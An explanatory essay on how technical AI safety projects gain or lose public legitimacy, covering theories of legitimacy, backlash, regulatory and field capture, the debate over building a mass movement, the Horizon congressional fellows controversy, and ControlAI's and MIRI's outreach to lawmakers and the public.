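# Public legitimacy and political engagement for technical AI safety projects

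## What legitimacy means for AI safety work, and how it can be lost

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable or testable. Several kinds of organisation do this work. Google DeepMind, an AI company, has its own safety team. Redwood Research is an independent laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models and funds research. Anthropic, whose founders made safety its stated purpose, trains some of the most capable models itself. The term "technical safety project" covers all four.

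AI safety work affects people who had no say in it. Everyone who uses a model is affected when a safety team trains it to refuse certain requests, and a testing body that misses a dangerous ability can expose even people who have never used a chatbot to harm. Funders also affect these people, less directly, through the work they choose to support. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which argues that the field needs more research on human beings, notes that institutions strongly influence which research agendas count, and that this also affects public debate and policy. Its examples of grants that went mainly to technical work are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK institute's Alignment Project. Both centre on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

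Safety researchers exercise a kind of power, though often a modest one, and they disagree about how much that power depends on everyone else's consent.

### Legitimacy and public support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". The descriptive sense concerns what people believe. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it have faith in it, whether because it is old, because they trust its leaders or because they trust its laws. Weber thought that such faith makes for steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. For example, a company that hands over its models for testing because it is convenient this year may stop next year.

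In the normative sense, power is legitimate if it is actually justified, regardless of what people believe. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it. John Locke thought it required the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. By Raz's test, a competent safety institute could have legitimate authority over AI developers even if hardly any voters had heard of it, whereas Locke would still require consent. Much of the argument among safety researchers reflects this disagreement.

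Public support, which is distinct from legitimacy, is approval of a policy or project, as shown in polls, votes or action. A person can tell a pollster that AI needs regulation and still think a company's safety team shouldn't write the rules. Conversely, people who voted against a government usually accept its right to govern.

### Where legitimacy comes from

*Proof of Stake*, a 2022 collection of essays by Vitalik Buterin, gives a more mechanical account of the descriptive sense. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, starts from what game theorists call coordination games, in which each person does best by doing what everyone else does, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on. On this account, an outcome is legitimate when people broadly accept it and play their part in it, each because they expect the others to do so. They don't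 have to like the outcome, but if enough people come to think it horrible, it may lose its legitimacy, "often at first gradually, then suddenly".

Buterin gives six sources of legitimacy and says that there are more:

- Force: people submit because they expect everyone else to be too scared to resist.
- Continuity: what people accepted yesterday, they accept today by default.
- Fairness: the arrangement fits an intuitive idea of what is fair.
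- Process: the outcome came out of a procedure that people already accept, as a law comes out of a parliament.
- Performance: the results satisfy people. Successful dictatorships are Buterin's example.
- Participation: people helped to make the choice, and they like to stay consistent with what they did before.

Most technical safety projects can't rely much on the first two, since they command no force and are too young to have much continuity. A government institute can draw some legitimacy from the process that created it. A safety team inside a company has its employer's permission and whatever record it has built, and perhaps not much else.

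Buterin's main example is the takeover of Steem, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no central operator) whose token holders could vote on who ran it. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, which owned about 20% of the tokens. The users did not trust Sun, so they voted to formalise what they saw as a long-standing gentlemen's agreement that the company held those tokens for the common good and would not vote with them. With the help of tokens held by cryptocurrency exchanges, Sun then won enough delegates to control the chain alone. The community responded by copying the entire ledger to a new chain, Hive, and moving there, along with many applications. Hive kept everyone's balance except those used in the takeover, including Sun's. Buterin concludes that the company never truly owned its tokens, because it could not use them in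 ways the community would not accept.

This applies only partly to AI. A ledger is easy to copy, but nobody can copy the data centres of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. A developer can still lose its staff, its customers, and the goodwill of outside researchers and officials. Buterin also grants that users will put up with a lot for a better product. Traders, for example, kept using the digital currency Tether through many scandals. People may well keep using an AI model whose maker they distrust for the same reason.

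### Participation, process and results

Political scientists sort the sources of legitimacy differently. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) builds on Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy, which uses David Easton's terms. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part and governments responding to them, while output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between: whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they do it, and whether affected groups get a hearing. This adds government *with* the people to Abraham Lincoln's government by, of and for the people.

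Participation, results and process do not compensate for one another equally. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) explains that scholars often assume good results can make up for thin participation, or wide participation for poor results. Good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad process can undermine the legitimacy gained from both. A testing body with faultless procedures still fails if it passes a dangerous model, and one with an excellent record can lose legitimacy once people learn that the companies it tests chose the tests.

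Safety work can't easily earn legitimacy through its results, because the public doesn't see the disasters it prevents. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths and change their demands accordingly. AI safety has no such count. Schmidt and Wood, writing about the European Union, think process is indispensable when citizens are far from the decisions and results are unclear in the short term. Both conditions apply to a safety institute, which can probably earn legitimacy soonest by being open about its methods.

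### Backlash and government intervention

A project can run for years without legitimacy and come to no harm. The trouble starts when somebody challenges it.

Backlash is organised or widespread opposition to a project, a group or its tactics. It often begins when outsiders cannot check a group's motives. Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, observed in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that when a safety group raises a lot of money, places people in government or urges a company to keep a model private, it looks from outside much like a grab for influence. Critics make this accusation in public. If most people have no reason of their own to trust the group, they come to believe the accusation, and officials begin to discount the group's advice whether or not it is sound. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior US officials were already watching the field's funding and readily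 dismissing input that they could link to its major donors, though this is one observer's account, from an essay against building a mass movement.

Governments can intervene by cutting a project's budget, changing its mandate, or putting pressure on a company through contracts and regulation. While AI looked like a niche subject, few politicians cared who controlled it. Ngo expects that to change as people come to see AI as a source of power, and as those who are very good at winning power struggles get involved. If a new government wants a testing body to look for different dangers, or for none, the staff need people outside to object. If voters have never heard of the body, a politician can overrule it with almost no political risk. The work then stops or changes purpose, and the specialists find other jobs. Public standing would make this kind of intervention riskier for politicians, though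 it would not rule it out.

### Capture

Capture is slower and harder to see. The body or movement survives, but it comes to serve someone else's ends.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to regulate. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying alone does not qualify, and neither does a bad law that no company wanted. Capture does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it begins when lawmakers who know they do not understand a fast-moving technology turn to people who do, most of whom work for the dominant companies. The public has a large stake in total, but each person's share is small, and few people turn up to argue over a technical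 definition, whereas the companies do.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and the capture of academic research in 10. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, whereas in the classic economic theory, established firms lobby for heavy rules that keep out competitors. Most also did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at the time.

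*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, listing 27 patterns of corporate capture and finding 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count is good evidence that companies try to shape rules and the debate about them, but weaker evidence that they got outcomes the public should regret, which is the harder half of Wei and colleagues' test. People now also use the word "capture" to attack proposals in ordinary politics. Leicht recounts in *The Flood* that prominent safety groups rejected a draft federal bill in 2026 as industry capture because it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, although it would also have strengthened and funded the US government's own testing body,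 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

When there is little public funding for independent research, companies fund it instead. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead to field capture, which biases a whole field without any fraud. A company funds honest scientists whose approach already suits it, choosing them from a varied pool, and then doesn't interfere with their work. They publish more and rise to senior posts, which spreads their approach. The company can also withhold inconvenient internal findings, or apply looser statistical standards to benefits than to harms. Researchers at Meta reported gains in well-being using a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). A collaboration with Meta on the 2020 US election used a stricter procedure. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump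 among people who had left the platform (p = 0.015). Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the drop as not significant, although it would have met the looser threshold.

Most of that evidence comes from social media, tobacco and soft drinks, and the evidence on AI safety is thinner. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research focuses more on alignment and testing before release than on problems such as bias in models already in use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Neither fact proves capture. Plenty of researchers work on alignment because they think it is the most important problem. But their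 sincerity doesn't rule out capture, because companies may select people for views they already hold.

People with other aims can also take over a movement. Sometimes these are its funders, because an organisation without many small supporters depends on a few large ones, who can steer it. Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that funders of the NAACP, the leading US civil rights organisation, used their money to turn it from its campaign against lynching and mob violence towards education. Francis later debated the case with the legal scholar John Fabian Witt in an exchange titled "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" (announced in Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, 2020). That question is hard to settle from outside, since leaders who give in to a donor look much like leaders who have changed their minds. Leicht worries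 that a safety movement's own recruits could take it over. To grow, the movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and those simpler causes could draw most of the support and push safety aside.

### From blogs to summits

This matters mainly because AI safety is no longer a subject for a few blogs, which is roughly how it began. Ngo's history covers both AI safety and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It is divided into three waves, which Ngo says is a simplification. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, writers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong worked out the basic ideas. In the second, people organised around these ideas. Open Philanthropy became a separate grant-making organisation, Nick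 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, OpenAI was founded, and DeepMind formed its safety team.

The third wave is one of large-scale influence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, leading AI scientists signed open letters about the dangers, and governments held summits and set up safety institutes. Mistakes also became more harmful because, unlike a failed start-up, which mostly hurts itself, a bad AI law hurts everyone under it. The field's habits changed more slowly than its reach. It had long played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", mostly behind the scenes, and wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some groups have since sought a mass audience, though attention is far from consent. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all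 the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single video that it paid an established creator to make with it.

People who work on AI safety now hold four broad positions on the public's role. Some would rely on expert influence, and fear that a mass movement would damage experts' credibility. Others want to build broad public support so that politicians have a reason to act and to keep acting. Ngo and others who worry about backlash want safety groups to seek less power and do more to inform people and keep power spread out. The fourth position is that the public should help decide what counts as safe.

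## The case for expert influence without a mass movement

The oldest reason for doing AI safety work quietly was the fear that publicity could start a race to build superintelligent machines. Warning people that such machines could be catastrophic would also tell them that the machines might be possible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) mostly criticises the insular habits that followed, but it grants that the fear was reasonable in hindsight. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

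The example isn't clear evidence against a mass movement, though, because OpenAI's founders were well-connected technologists, the kind of people an elite strategy is meant to persuade. The race has also already begun, so silence can't prevent it. Those who still favour expert influence mostly do so because they think specialists achieve more without a movement behind them. Anton Leicht has made this argument in the most detail.

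### Why Leicht opposes a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to release *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk for general readers, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, was gaining support. Leicht objects to funders and professionals building a movement for the public, but not to people taking up the subject on their own.

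His argument starts with what holds a movement together. Members commit themselves to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge success by those demands. Dropping one can feel like betrayal and split the group. Useful AI policy, however, keeps changing along with the technology. Leicht's example is a training threshold of 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic, above which a model would face extra rules. This works only while the amount of computing used in training is a fair guide to how dangerous a model is. It becomes a worse guide when developers get more out of the later stages of training, or out of the computing a model does while it answers a question. A movement built around that number would now be stuck with it, whereas a small group of specialists could replace it. (Experts can get stuck too: the EU's AI Act contains this very threshold, though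 the European Commission has the power to change it.)

Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He says the campaign could not mobilize those people on another issue, and notes that UKIP, the party most identified with leaving, did poorly in the years after the referendum. That example is less convincing now that many of the same voters have regrouped behind Nigel Farage's Reform UK. But AI safety doesn't have a demand as simple as leaving the EU, and its more achievable requests, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to attract mass support.

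A movement could change its demands more easily if everyone could see whether it was winning, but AI safety has no measure of progress like the count of road deaths. Some apparent victories could increase the risk. For example, if protests led companies to stop releasing their best models, the companies might keep using those models internally, where outsiders would have less influence over them.

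The lack of a clear demand also weakens the movement's influence over politicians. A lobbyist wants to be able to promise that voters will reward support for a particular bill. If the movement's members only want "AI regulation", a politician can satisfy them with a different bill that does little for safety. Leicht expects that, without a clear demand, the simpler causes recruits bring with them will take over the movement, especially before the 2028 presidential election, which he thinks will be populist.

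### Support that looks bought

Organising can also make politicians take existing public support less seriously. Leicht argues that politicians court a few thousand activists as a sign of what many other people feel, not for the activists' own votes. If a foundation turns out to have recruited the activists, politicians may start to discount spontaneous feeling as well. Leicht thinks public opposition influenced the 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws because it looked genuine.

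Two months after Leicht's essay, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation Leicht had feared. He blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar effort by donors linked to effective altruism, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is poor evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

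The episode only partly supports Leicht. It confirms that opponents will call public concern manufactured if they can. But the network that Sacks attacked included university laboratories, think tanks and blogs, and the lack of a mass movement had not protected them.

Leicht's remaining worry is the radical flank effect, the help or harm that extreme activists do to a cause's moderates. He reads the research as showing that moderates can benefit if the public sees them as clearly separate from the activists. He doubts that AI safety groups could keep that distance, because the same donors might fund both sides and most people know little else about the field. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had trouble with this even on its own staff. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks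 later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. According to Transformer, Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want the work shut down.

The same centre then incubated Humans First, the nearest thing so far to a test of Leicht's predictions, and gave it a start-up loan. Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement with a left and a right wing. Within about a month it had become a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. It also turned much of its effort to opposing data centres. Critics on the right called it an effective altruist front, and Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026) reports that this accusation seems to have played a large part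 in the rebranding. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which has also funded the Center for AI Safety.) Kremer says that the left and right simply organise differently, and that Humans First has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving.

The charge of astroturfing (passing off a funded campaign as spontaneous), the party split and the drift towards other causes all came within months. It is less clear how much damage they did. Transformer found that the criticism came mostly from posts on X and private conversations in Washington. Local residents at a protest against a data centre in New Jersey knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and had their own reasons for being angry. The group also had not dropped safety. The Washington Examiner's *From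 effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that in May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release.

### Narrow groups and quiet bargains

Leicht still wants experts to have outside support, from many small organisations that each speak for a particular group about something it already cares about. His model is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded at 15. It has used its standing as a voice for young people to advance legislation on child sexual abuse material. Other organisations could represent workers on jobs or artists on copyright. Such groups have less room to drift, because each has one subject and a constituency that cares about it. If one embarrasses itself, few people will blame safety researchers, since it never presented itself as an AI safety group.

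Such allies still have priorities of their own. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how child-safety groups, unions and populists joined safety advocates to defend state AI laws. Most of them would never give up those laws in exchange for narrow safety gains, which is roughly what the draft federal bill of 2026 offered. Encode itself now leads a broad coalition that includes bereaved mothers, family-first conservatives and Hollywood actors, so the line between a narrow group and a movement isn't sharp. Leicht's remedy is separate safety organisations and funding channels to reach security hawks, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists in their own terms, so that opponents can't attack them all as one cluster.

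In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argues for keeping some AI policies from becoming salient, meaning important to voters compared with other issues. Once an aspect of AI becomes highly salient, he argues, policy on it follows the public mood more than the merits. If unemployment rises for any reason, for instance, people will blame AI. He still thinks public pressure works well for blocking bills and is needed for some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after AI job losses, which he doubts Congress would ever agree to quietly. But rules for the most capable models and international treaties need precision, because a rule that is slightly wrong can do more harm than good. For these, he would have both industry and safety groups use their political money to discourage politicians from turning the issue into a public fight while officials and experts work out a compromise.

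### The argument from short timelines

The other main argument for the expert route is speed. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* (2025), a short post whose author is unsure of the answer, points out that lobbying officials is probably quicker than changing the minds of a whole population. That matters a great deal if dangerous AI may be only a few years away. The abolition of slavery in Britain, which campaigners sometimes cite as a hopeful example, was slow. Transformer notes that the abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, two decades before the 1807 Act against the slave trade, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

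Advocates also can't count on events to persuade people in time. Most people start to care about a danger when it affects their daily lives. Small pandemics are more common than huge ones, so the world usually gets some warning before a huge one. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that AI with the wrong goals may instead be "all or nothing". In that case, a strategy that depends on public alarm works only if AI advances gradually enough to cause limited, visible harm first.

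*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* also argues that officials often handle future dangers without popular demand. Its examples are biological weapons and asteroids, along with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and US controls on chip exports. Quiet work also makes it easier to keep both parties involved. If one party became "pro-safety", the other would be harder to work with, and any concern that didn't fit the first party's outlook would get less attention.

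The asteroid comparison overstates the prospects of the expert strategy. Hardly any company loses money when astronomers track an asteroid, whereas safety rules can cost AI developers a great deal, and they can afford lobbyists. Gains that did not depend on voters are also easy to reverse. Transformer lists the executive order among the main successes of the "inside game", alongside the UK institute and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. The post's author takes some of the objections seriously and accepts that climate activists have arguably built a successful popular movement around a mainly future risk.

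### The dispute over congressional fellows

Expert influence depends on trust, and an October 2023 Politico article gave many people a reason to withhold it. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon, revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before and given nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

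Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought experts funded by Open Philanthropy might help bring in licences for advanced AI, which would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

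Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the group had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophes. He called it "misguided" to suggest that financial interests motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. The OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 fits less well with his account of screening. It said the fellowship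 would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity.

Technology companies also funded congressional AI fellows. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had together provided about 35% of the money for another group of six fellows. Horizon had contributed $150,000 to the same programme. Outside fellowships exist largely because Congress has too few technical staff of its own. The staff shortage and the companies' involvement make the funders' motives look more ordinary, but people who dislike the practice won't object to it less because it is common.

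In July 2024, after the story ran, Senator Ted Cruz asked four federal agencies whether the Biden administration had relied on staff paid from outside the government to carry out its AI order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. His letter to the National Science Foundation cites the Politico article (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* made the same charge about Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House while on leave from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The Washington Examiner also reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500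 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The fellowship survived all this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an unfriendly account from 2025, reports that Horizon placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation recruited some too. Politicians who saw the fellows' work firsthand apparently still found them useful. The suspicion came mainly from outsiders, many of whom learned of the funding from the press. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. More openness from the start might have prevented some of the damage.

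### Congress will act anyway

Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First before leaving the group, sees a deeper problem with the expert strategy. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the law. If safety advocates stay out of politics, their concerns will be left out. On this view, the debate will be noisy whatever experts do, and they can only choose whether to have allies in it.

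Leicht accepts part of this. He expects some AI issues to become salient whatever anyone does, and suggests preparing sensible policies that politicians can adopt when that happens. His strategy also relies on public support more than its name suggests. He thinks AI safety already has enough latent popular support and wants to avoid spoiling it, but somebody has to turn that support into pressure. In the fight over state AI laws, he says, that pressure reached senators through populists such as Steve Bannon, over whom the experts had little control.

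Leicht acknowledges the drawbacks. He told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between the small circle of people who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. In *The Flood* he grants that his plans for political money may look undemocratic and elitist. He also admits that keeping an issue quiet delays the public's say, which troubles him. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge them on the result. This requires AI companies to be willing to compromise. He concedes that if they spend heavily to block every rule, it is rational for advocates of regulation to take the issue to the public.

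## The case for building broad public support

Many campaigners think AI companies already spend heavily to block every rule. Venture capitalists and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections). By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

Companies also meet ministers far more often than their critics do. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies in UK government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. As both writers acknowledge, meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so the count is evidence of access but only weak evidence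 of influence.

Public support gives politicians a reason to back strict rules on AI. A legislator who votes for such rules may face a well-funded opponent at the next election. If hardly any voters know about the rules, few will reward the legislator for taking that risk, however good the experts' advice was. For the same reason, Trump probably lost few votes by rescinding Biden's order on AI. Alex McCoy, then at Humans First, told Transformer that persuasion alone will never outweigh the industry's money, and that safety advocates need allies who have power of their own.

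People who accept the case for broad public support disagree about what to tell the public. Some want to talk plainly about extinction. Others would start with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, and build an alliance of people who already care about those issues.

### ControlAI's briefings

The British nonprofit ControlAI is the clearest example of the direct approach. It began with short campaigns on the 2023 Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, but found it hard to tell what difference it had made. In December 2024 it started contacting UK lawmakers about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

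Gabriel Alfour, who devised this plan, explained it in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* in February 2026. He thinks other policy groups have misjudged the obstacle. They assume that politicians will find talk of extinction too strange, so they bring up milder subjects. In his experience most politicians have simply never heard the argument. His method has four steps:

1. Attention. ControlAI sends emails to lawmakers it has no connection with, and buys advertisements to reach the public.
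2. Information. Staff brief each lawmaker individually. The evidence Alfour shares most often is the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called extinction from AI a risk that the world should treat as a priority.
3. Persuasion. ControlAI mostly skips this. Alfour calls it the easiest step, because people who learn that they might die tend to care.
4. Action. Staff suggest something this particular lawmaker can do, starting with signing a public statement.

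By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had supported the campaign. Some of the 112 signed without a briefing, so these figures don't give the success rate of briefings. Among lawmakers who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed after a meeting, lgonza reports from ControlAI's data. The number of supporters reached 125 by early May, with about three full-time staff working on the campaign. It may have levelled off since then, as ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the figure as "over 125" in August.

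The method seems to work in at least one other country. ControlAI's only employee in Canada had briefed more than 135 lawmakers by late November 2026, and over 40 publicly supported its Canadian statement, according to Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*

ControlAI has won parliamentarians' support quickly by the standards of British campaigning. lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or roughly 45 a year. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, so the comparison isn't independent. Backing a particular bill, as Zero Hour's supporters do, is also a firmer commitment than backing ControlAI's statement.

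The most successful campaign in the comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, worked quite differently. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began in 2005. ControlAI has also tried to generate letters, and its head, Andrea Miotti, says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that more than 30,000 people in the UK and the US have contacted their lawmakers through its website. But lgonza estimates that constituents' emails alone won only five to ten of the UK supporters. ControlAI's British results are therefore better evidence that politicians will listen to blunt talk about extinction than that voters will push them to act on it.

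### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

Lawmakers can join ControlAI's campaign by sending a short email, according to its *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have warned of extinction from AI. They agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban or name a bill, and signatories can vote however they like afterwards.

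A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. The commenter then looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or something about deepfakes or data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but the result fits the worry that signing took little commitment. Alfour replied that the post made a narrower claim, that experts were wrong to say politicians could not hear about extinction. The signatures are good evidence for that narrower claim.

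Supporters may also want quite different things. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. She also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, she told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

Some signatories have gone further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a full bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence and restrict work leading up to it. The bill would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs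 and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If most of them were among the 93 supporters ControlAI had at Westminster in May, a large share of those supporters were willing to move from a general statement to an outright ban.

The UK government refused to back a bill banning superintelligent AI, but it was still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills like this one, from MPs outside the government, very rarely become law.

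Burnham changed his position late in 2026. He declared that humans must always keep control of AI, set up a cabinet committee on the subject and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The lawmakers' letter had also asked him to use the G20. But a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credited the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. ControlAI's briefings may have helped, but the government's own technical experts seem to have done more to move the prime minister.

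The campaign relies on work by testing bodies and company safety teams. This is awkward for Alfour, who thinks that jobs there mostly distract people from telling politicians the truth. The same commenter noticed that Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

### A research institute turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more drastic change. From 2000 to about 2022, it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without causing a catastrophe. According to MIRI (2025), it now spends most of its effort warning people and working out how governments could stop the race to build such AI, though it still supports a little technical work.

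MIRI's main effort in 2025 was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers ranged from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, to Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced them, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect.

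MIRI's fame didn't immediately bring in much money. Its fundraiser that winter aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a $1.6 million matching grant. Even so, its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March, according to MIRI (2026).

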